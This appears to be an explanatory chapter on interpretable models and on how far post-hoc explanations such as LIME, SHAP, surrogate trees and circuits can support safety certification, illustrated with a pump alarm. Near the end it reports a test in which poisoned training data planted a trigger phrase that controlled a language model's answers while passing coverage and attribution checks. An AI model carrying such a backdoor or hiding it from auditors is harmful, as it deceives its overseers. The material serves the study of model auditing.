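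To make a point claim, a person looks up the value on each curve and adds the values to the constant. For a region claim, they instead add the lowest value each curve takes in the region. Suppose the pump trips when the total is above 0, the constant is −5, the vibration curve is never below 6 when V exceeds 11, and the temperature curve is never below −0.5. The total is then at least 0.5 whenever V exceeds 11, so the pump always trips in that region.

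Terms that depend on a pair of inputs make this proof harder. If the model also had a surface for temperature (T) and vibration (V) that fell to −0.8 somewhere in the region, the lowest values would sum to −0.3 and the proof would fail. The claim might still be true, because the terms might not reach their lowest values at the same reading. But if the model has, for example, 30 steps for temperature and 20 for vibration, there are at most 600 combinations, and a computer can check them all.

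### A dangerous rule in the pneumonia data

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients were at high risk of death and needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

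The researchers found the misleading asthma pattern in readable rules learned by a separate program. This pattern could have led a model to send patients with asthma home. The researchers knew how to correct it in the neural network, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned, and used logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model fitted to the records of 14,199 patients. The model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it as well, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, reports that the researchers believe the 1990s network had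 also learned the chest-pain pattern, although the rule-learning program had not revealed it. Reading one model can therefore suggest faults to look for in another, but it can't show that the other has none.

Developers can repair an additive model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. The repaired model may score worse on similar records, because patients with asthma did survive more often. Caruana (2022) says in a lecture that the original model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

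The curves also showed gaps in the data. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. An assessor can still read the model's output for a heart rate of 80 off the curve, but no patient's record supports that output.

Recognising these faults required medical knowledge, and sometimes that wasn't enough. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, but couldn't tell whether the second was real, an effect of how doctors treat patients over 85, or an artefact of the model.

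### Monotonic constraints

Developers can prevent some of these faults by constraining the model during training to be monotonic in chosen inputs, so that raising one of them, with the others unchanged, never moves the output in the wrong direction. For example, they could require that having asthma never lowers the predicted risk. The pump engineers could require that a rise in temperature or vibration never changes "trip" to "run".

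If the pump's alarm meets this constraint, the engineers can check the region claim with one test. When the sensors report in tenths, the mildest reading in the region is T = 20, V = 11.1. Every other reading in the region is at least as hot and has at least as much vibration, so if the alarm trips at the mildest reading, it must trip at all 90,090. The tree passes this test. The original score fails because it reaches only 12.1 at the mildest reading, below its threshold of 14.

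The engineers first have to establish that the model is monotonic, which is straightforward for readable models:

- In a points score, no input has negative points.
- In an additive model without pairs, no curve ever goes down.
- In a tree, no increase in an input leads from a "trip" leaf to a "run" leaf.

Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM can enforce the condition for a score by allowing only points of zero or more. It also accepts direct requirements for a group of inputs, such as a predicted risk of at least 90% for every man with high blood pressure. For a pump score of the form "trip if aT + bV > c", with a at least zero and b above zero, the region claim becomes the requirement 20a + 11b ≥ c. The training program then considers only scores that satisfy it. If the best one is still too inaccurate, the proof of optimality shows that the search didn't miss a better one, so the requirements are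 too strict for a score of that form.

A constraint can also introduce an error into a model. In the pneumonia data, risk was high at heart rates of 10 to 30 and 125 to 200. A model in which risk could only rise with heart rate could not show that a very slow pulse is more dangerous than a normal one. Experts therefore need to justify each constraint before developers impose it.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

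Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, her term for models that are too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. Her reasons are that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that black boxes are often no more accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as age or blood pressure. If both are true, a developer who chooses a black box for this kind of data often gives up certainty about what the model does without gaining accuracy.

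She also gives practical reasons to prefer a simple model. COMPAS uses 130 or more factors, so if clerks enter 1% of them incorrectly, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it separately, but some may not know that the score leaves it out. With a three-rule model, they could see that it was missing.

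Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Reading the results helped the team find errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records had been produced, and fixing these improved performance significantly.

Rudin considers a rule that would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule would fit easily into the fourth stage of AMLAS, where developers record why they chose a type of model.

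The main practical objection to interpretable models is that they often require harder computation and more time from experts. Rudin accepts this, but says the consequences of a flawed model outweigh the extra effort in high-stakes work. She also allows that some tasks might require a complete black box, although she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is weaker evidence about tasks outside those fields, such as recognising pedestrians.

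### Many equally accurate models

To explain why accurate and readable models might be common, Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In symbols, it contains every model f with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where L(f) is the error of f, L* is the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves, and ε is the extra error that developers will tolerate. A limited amount of data often can't distinguish between many different models, so the set may be large. A large and varied set probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this as a plausible argument and not a proof, and it gives developers a reason to search for a simple model but no guarantee of finding one.

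Models in the set can still give different predictions for the same case. Liu and colleagues give two breast-cancer scores from the FasterRisk collection, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on the same test data. The two scores give different risks for a biopsy patient aged 50 whose lesion is oval, with a margin that is neither smooth and well defined nor spiky. One subtracts two points for the oval shape and gives a 22.8% risk of cancer. The other does not use oval shape, adds a point because she is over 45, and gives 34.6%. If doctors acted only on risks above 30%, they would act on the second score but not the first.

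The pump's tree and its original score disagree on about 6% of the range of readings. If the test records contain few of those readings, the two will have almost the same accuracy, even though only the tree satisfies the region claim. A developer with several equally accurate models should therefore check which ones satisfy the safety claims and choose among those.

A large Rashomon set also makes retraining risky. Rudin notes that a small change in the data can make an algorithm produce a completely different model with similar accuracy. An assessor who had approved the old decision tree would then have to read the new one in full.

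### How much accuracy is lost

Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with larger models on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs on patients not in the training data.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
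| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (trees that correct each other) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for most accurate on the second. Similarly, Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS matched random forests at predicting rearrest and whether police would find a weapon in a search. Rudin reports that interpretable models also did as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring competition.

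One clear exception is the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues, where the neural network scored about 0.1 higher than logistic regression and a decision tree. They did not report an additive model or an optimal tree, either of which might have narrowed the gap. The choice of readable model can matter, as on the second task in the table, where logistic regression is about 0.03 behind and the additive model is level.

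These comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't test Rudin's claim against the strongest methods for tabular data in 2025 and 2026. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) also warns that its final model may be less accurate. It first trains an explainable boosting machine for accuracy and then lets experts remove or add terms.

Developers can measure the accuracy gap for their own task by training both kinds of model on the same data. For certification, its size may matter less than whether each model meets the requirement. Suppose the pump's tree misses 1 in 1,200 overloads and a network misses 1 in 2,000. If both figures are reliable, both models meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the tree has the advantage that anyone can verify the region claim. If the tree misses 1 in 800, it doesn't meet the limit, even if it is easy to read.

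Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on meaningful inputs, which images and raw signals don't provide. If the pump's sensor sent 10,000 measurements a second instead of a single vibration level, a tree could test whether measurement 4,317 was above 0.2. The result would mean nothing to an engineer, and it would change if the recording started a moment later. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels is not a useful explanation of an image.

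She suggests using a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. For a photograph of a bird, it might find that the head resembles the head of a clay-colored sparrow in an earlier photograph. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so the explanation is not post-hoc. But the network also learns how to measure resemblance, and a person can't read that measure. A person can see afterwards why the network chose "sparrow", but can't reliably predict what it will do with the next photograph.

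### What a reader can still get wrong

The path through a tree can include conditions that make no difference. At T = 95, V = 8, the path through the pump's tree is "V ≤ 11, T > 90, V > 7". The last two conditions are enough to trip the alarm, but an operator reading the full path might wrongly conclude that it tripped partly because vibration was below 11.

A redundant condition can also hide a fault, such as the rule's failure to protect a very hot pump with low vibration. At 118 °C and 3 mm/s, the path is "V ≤ 11, T > 90, V ≤ 7", which looks as though the temperature had been taken into account and found safe. An engineer who saw only "V ≤ 7" would be more likely to notice that temperature makes no difference at such low vibration.

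*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) also found a redundant condition in one path of a textbook tree with only three paths, and it lists other books and surveys whose trees have the same problem. Computers can remove these conditions quickly. In the experiments in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), removing them took at most 0.4 seconds per tree for one group of trees, and 0.06 seconds on average.

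Correlated inputs cause another problem, because scores that agree on the training data can differ when a sensor fails. Suppose the pump has two thermometers, T₁ and T₂, that always agree in the training data. The scores 0.05T₁ + V and 0.025T₁ + 0.025T₂ + V then give the same total on every training record. If the pump is at 100 °C and the second thermometer fails and reads 20 °C, temperature still adds 5 to the first score but only 3 to the second. With the second score, vibration must therefore be 2 mm/s higher before the alarm trips. The engineers can calculate this in advance because they can read the score, but nothing in the training data favours the safer version.

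*Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) states that explainable boosting machines reduce the effects of correlation by training on one input at a time in very small steps. This can make the curves more stable, but the training data still lacks records in which the thermometers disagree. Correlation can also make repairs incomplete. The pneumonia model has a separate curve for wheezing, so part of the asthma effect might remain after developers set the asthma curve to zero.

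A short model is also only as readable as its inputs. Engineers often combine raw measurements into new inputs before training. "Trip if component 3 > 0.4" is a short rule, but if component 3 is a weighted sum of 200 vibration frequencies, nobody can tell from the rule which pumps will stop. The assessor would have to examine the formula for component 3 as part of the model. Inputs with familiar names can also mislead, like the heart rate of 0 that usually belonged to a patient with a normal pulse.

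Finally, a model of a readable type can grow too complex to read. An explainable boosting machine can include terms that combine three inputs, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the model's global explanations don't display them. An assessor who looked only at those explanations would miss part of the model.

The additive model that predicted returns to hospital had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients, and estimated that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. A doctor can use such a list to understand a single prediction, but an assessor can't read a region claim from it. A program could test the claim by adding up the lowest values of all 4,456 terms, but the assessor would then have to trust the program.

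## Explaining a model that cannot be read directly

If the pump's tree misses too many overloads and only the network meets the limit, the engineers have to use a model they can't read. The network calculates a score from temperature (T) and vibration (V) and trips the pump when the score is above 0. The engineers can run it on any pair of readings and use post-hoc methods to explain its outputs. The predictions they can safely make from an explanation depend on what the method calculates.

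### Local formulas and gradients

LIME explains an output with a straight-line formula fitted to the scores of nearby inputs. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (f(z) − b − w·z)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where z is a nearby input, f(z) is the network's score for it, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small.

Suppose the score at T = 95, V = 8 is 1, and LIME gives temperature a weight of 0.1 and vibration a weight of 0.5. By this formula, the score falls to 0 when the pump cools to 85 °C, so the alarm should still trip at 88 °C. If the network switches to "run" at 90 °C, that prediction is wrong. LIME may have drawn too few inputs below 90 °C to detect the switch, or it may have drawn many and averaged over both sides. Its formula gives reasonable guesses about inputs like the ones it drew, but any of those guesses may be wrong.

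A gradient is the slope of the score at a single input, or how fast the score changes as each reading changes. If each neuron is either off or passes on a weighted sum, the slope predicts the score exactly until a neuron switches on or off. But engineers can't tell from the slope how far away the next switch is. For example, the slope for vibration could be zero at V = 6.9 because the neuron that responds to vibration only switches on at 7. In a small network, engineers can calculate the distance to the nearest switch from the weights. This gives them a true claim about a region of inputs, though usually a very small one.

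For images, a saliency map often shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. At best, it lets a person predict which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly. Some maps don't allow even that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A map of what a network has learned should change in both tests. Maps of plain gradients did change, but maps from some popular methods barely changed, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

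### Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. The value for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, such as the readings of a normally running pump. The formula is equivalent to switching the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that input j makes.

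Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (1, 1). Switching either input first leaves the output at 0, and then switching the other raises it to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Another model outputs 1 if either x₁ or x₂ is 1. The first input to switch from 0 to 1 raises the output to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so the values are again 0.5 and 0.5. But if only x₂ falls to 0, the "or" model still outputs 1, while the "and" model outputs 0.

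For the pump, x₁ could mean "temperature above 90 °C" and x₂ "vibration above 7". An alarm that needs both conditions would have the same explanation as one that needs either. An assessor with only the explanation couldn't tell whether the alarm would still trip an overheated, shaking pump if its thermometer failed and read 20 °C.

A different baseline can separate these two models. If v(S) averages the output over all possible values of the inputs outside S, each input scores 0.375 in the "and" model and 0.125 in the "or" model. But other models then become indistinguishable. Suppose two models both output 1 at (1, 1):

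- Model A outputs 0.8 at (0, 0), and 0 when exactly one input is 1.
- Model B outputs 0 at (0, 0), and 0.4 when exactly one input is 1.

Models A and B have the same average output, 0.45, and in each model both inputs have a Shapley value of 0.275 at (1, 1). If one input falls to 0, Model A outputs 0 and Model B outputs 0.4.

Some predictions from Shapley values are sound. The values always add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, although running the model twice would give the same difference. In the versions above, an exactly computed nonzero value also proves that the model uses the corresponding input somewhere, which can show that a model relies on an input it shouldn't.

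Shapley values are most informative when the model is a weighted sum. Each input's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between the input and its average. Suppose the pump's score were 0.05T + V, with average readings of 60 °C and 5 mm/s. At T = 95 and V = 8, the Shapley values would be 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 for temperature and 3 for vibration. Dividing them by the differences, 35 and 3, gives the weights, which determine the whole model apart from a constant. However, the engineers need to know already that the model is a weighted sum, and they could read such a model directly.

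### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual is a changed input that produces a different output. For the pump at T = 95, V = 8, one might be "at 90 °C the alarm would not have tripped". The engineers can confirm it by running the network once, so it is a reliable point claim. It becomes a region claim only if an exhaustive search found no smaller change that reverses the output.

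A formal sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever the others do. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it for a model f and an input v. A set X is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v),

and no input can be dropped from X without breaking this guarantee. They also define contrastive explanations, which are the smallest sets of inputs whose values would have to change to make a different output possible. In the "and" model at (1, 1), the only sufficient reason is both inputs together, and changing either one reverses the output. In the "or" model, either input is a sufficient reason, and both have to change.

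Unlike an attribution, a sufficient reason is by definition a claim about every input in a region. If "V = 12" is a sufficient reason for tripping, the alarm trips at 12 mm/s at every temperature in the domain, but it may not trip at 12.1 mm/s. To establish that the alarm trips whenever V exceeds 11, the engineers would need to know that each of the 90 possible readings from 11.1 to 20.0 is a sufficient reason. If they had already proved that more vibration never turns "trip" into "run", they would need to know this only for 11.1.

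Sufficient reasons are harder to compute than attributions. Fast methods exist for decision trees, but a network requires a solver that accounts for every value of the inputs outside the set. The result can also be unhelpful. At T = 95, V = 8, the sufficient reason might be both readings, in which case the engineers learn only that the alarm trips at that point.

### Surrogate trees and the fidelity trap

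A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to copy the network's outputs instead of the correct answers. It is a global explanation that people can read like any other tree, and the rule extracted from the pump's network is one example. The tree predicts the network's behaviour correctly wherever the two agree, so its usefulness depends on which inputs they disagree on.

Suppose the engineers compare the tree with the network on 10,000 cases and the two agree on 98%. If 100 of the cases are dangerous, all 100 could be among the 200 disagreements. The tree would then agree with the network on 9,800 of the 9,900 ordinary cases and on none of the dangerous ones. If the tree tripped the pump in every dangerous case, an assessor reading it would conclude that the alarm was safe, although the network had not tripped the pump in any of them.

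If F is the overall fidelity and d is the share of dangerous cases, the fidelity on dangerous cases could be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/d, or zero if this is negative.

With d = 1%, an overall fidelity of 99.9% guarantees only 90% fidelity on the dangerous cases. Guaranteeing 99% on those cases requires an overall fidelity of 99.99%, or one disagreement in 10,000. Measuring fidelity on the dangerous cases separately is much easier. For the pump, a computer could compare the tree and the network at all 201,201 possible pairs of readings and list any disagreements. Every statement about the tree would then be proven for the network too, apart from the listed exceptions.

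### When explanations disagree

Different methods can explain the same output very differently. The table compares several explanations of the "and" and "or" models at (1, 1). A gradient requires inputs that can vary smoothly, so the models take the forms x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which give the usual answers when the inputs are 0 or 1. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, averages the slope for each input along a straight line from the baseline to the point being explained, then multiplies that average by the change in that input.

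| Explanation | "x₁ and x₂" | "x₁ or x₂" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values, average baseline | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Sufficient reasons | Both inputs together | Either input |
| Smallest counterfactual | One input falls to 0 | Both inputs fall to 0 |

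For the "or" model, the gradient is zero for both inputs, while Shapley values divide all the credit between them. Both results are correct, because a slight change to one input leaves the output at 1, and the two inputs together raised it from 0 to 1. The gradient happens to predict the output correctly when one input falls to 0, but it wrongly predicts that the output would still be 1 if both did.

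*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared which inputs different explanation methods ranked highest, and the order and signs the methods gave those inputs. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners mostly resolved the conflicts by rules of thumb. An unexplained choice of method is a weakness in certification, because a developer could try several and report the one that looks best.

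### Logical objections to Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for the output, and irrelevant otherwise. They found that an irrelevant input can have the largest Shapley value. Their example is a small decision tree with four yes/no inputs. It outputs 1 only when input 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and the only sufficient reason is that inputs 2, 3 and 4 are all 0. Input 1 makes no difference once those three are fixed, so it is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12.

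They then calculated exact Shapley values for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no variables, at all 16 inputs. The last column of the table gives their counts as a share of the 1,048,544 pairs of function and input.

| Problem | Functions with the problem at one or more inputs | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
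| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The most serious problems are rare in this count. The count also gives every function equal weight, and most of these functions look nothing like what a training program would learn from real data, so we can't use the percentages to predict how often SHAP will mislead someone about a working model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that exhaustive counts like this are feasible only when there are only a few inputs.

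An input that is "irrelevant" to the output in one case can still affect it in others. In the example, input 1 is irrelevant at (0, 0, 0, 0), but it decides the output if input 2 changes to 1. An engineer who took "irrelevant" to mean that input 1 never affects the output would be wrong, and its non-zero Shapley value would be the better guide. The dispute arises partly because the two methods measure different things. Sufficient reasons identify what guarantees this output, while Shapley values average changes in the output across many other combinations of input values.

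Even so, some Shapley values are hard to defend as measures of importance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no inputs. When input 1 is 1, the model's output is always 1. When input 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if input 2 is 1 and −0.5 if input 2 is 0. When both inputs are 1, input 1 alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and input 2's is 0.25. Learning input 1 before input 2 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after input 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't show that an input has no effect.

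Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average output in the formula with a measure based on sufficient reasons. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares these corrected scores with SHAP's and finds that the most important inputs often differ. In the slowest of its comparisons, computing the corrected scores took 48.9 seconds on average and computing SHAP's took 281.3.

The correction may make rankings more trustworthy, but it doesn't make behaviour predictable. Suppose v(S) is 1 when fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output, and 0 when it doesn't. In the "and" model, only the two inputs together have a value of 1, while in the "or" model each input has that value by itself. Each input again scores 0.5 in both models.

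### An impossibility theorem

The "and" and "or" models are a special case of a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

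For example, suppose a pump alarm reads only vibration, V, and its score is 0 at the baseline V = 0 and 1 at V = 8. Completeness requires the attribution for vibration at V = 8 to be 1, however the score behaves in between. One network's score might rise steadily by 0.125 for every mm/s, while another's might climb to 3 at V = 4 and then fall by 0.5 for every mm/s. Both networks give vibration the same attribution at V = 8, but increasing V to 9 raises the first network's score to 1.125, making the alarm more likely to trip, and lowers the second's to 0.5, making it less likely.

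Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any attribution and any behaviour near the input. Someone can keep the model unchanged near the input and bend it elsewhere until the attribution reaches whatever number they choose. Now suppose an assessor uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls near V = 8. Let specificity be the chance of answering correctly for the worst-case rising model, and sensitivity the same chance for the worst-case falling model. The theorem states that

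specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. The possible models must also include some that can bend freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but the theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums because they can't. The theorem also covers only an assessor who knows nothing about the model beyond the attribution.

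Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they asked whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 versions of each example, with the input moved by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted those answers.

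SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the networks were nearly linear around each example. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline was the average of the data than when it was the lowest value of each input.

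*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. This doesn't help distinguish "and" from "or", because a complete score for the pair would be 1 in both models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times near the input instead. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether moving one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than L per unit. With n random runs, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

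1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance. For ten inputs moving together, about 20,000 runs are enough in one realistic case, by the paper's calculation. A small network can complete these runs in moments, so its assessor has little reason to infer the results from an attribution.

### What attributions are still good for

Supporters of attributions can accept most of these results and reply that critics expect the wrong thing from attributions. They can argue that an attribution compares an input with a baseline, and that the comparison is meaningful only if the baseline suits the question. For example, Shapley values give a reasonable answer to "Why did this pump trip when a normal pump at 60 °C doesn't?" if the normal pump is the baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that identifying the right baseline for a prediction task in advance requires detailed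 knowledge of the data and the model.

A stronger reply is that attributions help people find faults and ideas that they then check by other means. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a case in which SHAP identified the most important structures in a turbulent flow. Researchers then trained a controller to act on those structures, and it worked very effectively. If SHAP had picked the wrong structures, the controller's poor performance would have revealed the mistake. The paper also warns that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

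The pump engineers could use attributions in the same way. If SHAP attributed a large share of the score to a sensor that should be irrelevant, they would look for the cause and might find an error in the data. A false alarm would take them an afternoon to investigate. It would be dangerous, however, to infer that an input is safe to ignore because its attribution is small. People can also manipulate explanations to make a bad model look acceptable.

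### Whether certifying predictions is enough

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint from August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis argue that regulators can't solve the problem of unreliable attributions by ignoring explanations and certifying models on their predictions alone. They define a prediction-side certificate as any measure that depends only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data. Examples include accuracy and coverage (how often a set of likely answers contains the correct one).

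According to the theorem, two models can be identical on every such measure while their explanations and their accuracy in service differ greatly. The proof constructs such a pair. Suppose the pump's alarm has a third input, u, from a backup sensor that reads 0 throughout the certification data. One network does not use u, and the other subtracts 8u from the score. Their outputs are identical on all the certification data. If the sensor starts to read 1 in service, the second network's score drops by 8 and the alarm may stop tripping.

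Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial 12-input problem and an extra input that was always zero in the certification data. The two models made identical predictions on that data. On later data in which the extra input was active, one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that vary slightly. When the extra input had a standard deviation of up to 0.1, coverage differed by less than 0.005.

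The mathematics is simple and correct, but the result depends heavily on comparing the networks only on certification data. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's structure, such as its weights or gradients. But an engineer who can choose the inputs could run both networks with u = 1 and see the difference. If the operational design domain includes u = 1, a proof over the whole domain would also reveal the difference. The theorem is therefore a good argument against certifying a model only on data that resembles everyday use, but a weaker argument for requiring explanations.

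The type of explanation also matters. If the score is a weighted sum, the Shapley value of u is 0 for both networks, whatever the weight, because u never differs from its average in the certification data. An assessor who used SHAP on that data would miss the fault. The fault is visible in the weight itself, which again favours a model that people can read.

The preprint's tests on real data give mixed support. One test used 30,066 messages from Telegram and a model that predicted which ones people would forward widely. The researchers tampered with the training data so that the model learned a false shortcut. At the strongest level of tampering, the shortcut fooled the model 88% of the time, up from 28% without tampering. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and accuracy on similarly tampered data rose from 73% to 89%. The explanation measure, which compares the model's attributions with those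 of a trusted reference model, rose from 0.10 to 0.18, as it should. But the preprint sets the limit for this measure at 0.20, so even the worst model would have passed.

Shakhovska and colleagues also report that the two kinds of certificate fail under different conditions. Coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May as the news changed, while the explanation measure stayed the same. The lack of change is not very informative, because they calculated the measure from the weights of a model trained in January, which stayed fixed. The measure did vary with the amount of training data, rising from 0.13 with 4,000 messages to 0.33 with 300. Developers who retrain a model on little data could therefore get one that works quite differently.

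Both certificates failed in a test with a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters. At the higher levels of tampering, a planted phrase controlled the model's answer in at least 99% of cases, but coverage stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 and the attributions did not reveal the phrase's influence. The researchers had calculated the attributions only on texts without the phrase, where the phrase's share was bound to be close to zero.

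## Working out the algorithm inside a small neural network

Attributions relate a network's output to its inputs but do not show the steps in between. Engineers can also try to work out those steps, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. If the pump engineers found that one neuron responds only when vibration exceeds 11, and traced how its signal reaches the output, they might be able to predict the alarm's behaviour at readings they had never tested.

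### Finding and testing a mechanism

Researchers usually start with one behaviour and look for a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour mostly by itself. They propose what each component computes, then change or remove components to check whether the outputs change as predicted.

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's value with zero or with its average. Another common test is patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the network. For the pump, the engineers would run the network at V = 12, where it trips, and at V = 5, where it doesn't. In the third run they would use V = 12 again but give the supposed vibration neuron its value from the V = 5 run. If the output changes to "run", the network needed that neuron in order to trip. Putting the neuron's V = 12 value into the V =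 5 run tests whether the neuron is enough to cause a trip.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because if two neurons do the same job, changing one of them may leave the output the same.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered an unusually complete algorithm from a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters, far too many to read.

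This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours, and the network turns each number into an angle:

1. For inputs a and b, it computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is correct.
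4. It adds up these scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

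The first evidence for this algorithm was that values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights that turn neuron values into scores. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduced these weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency also explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's value.

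The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error used in training. Keeping only the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

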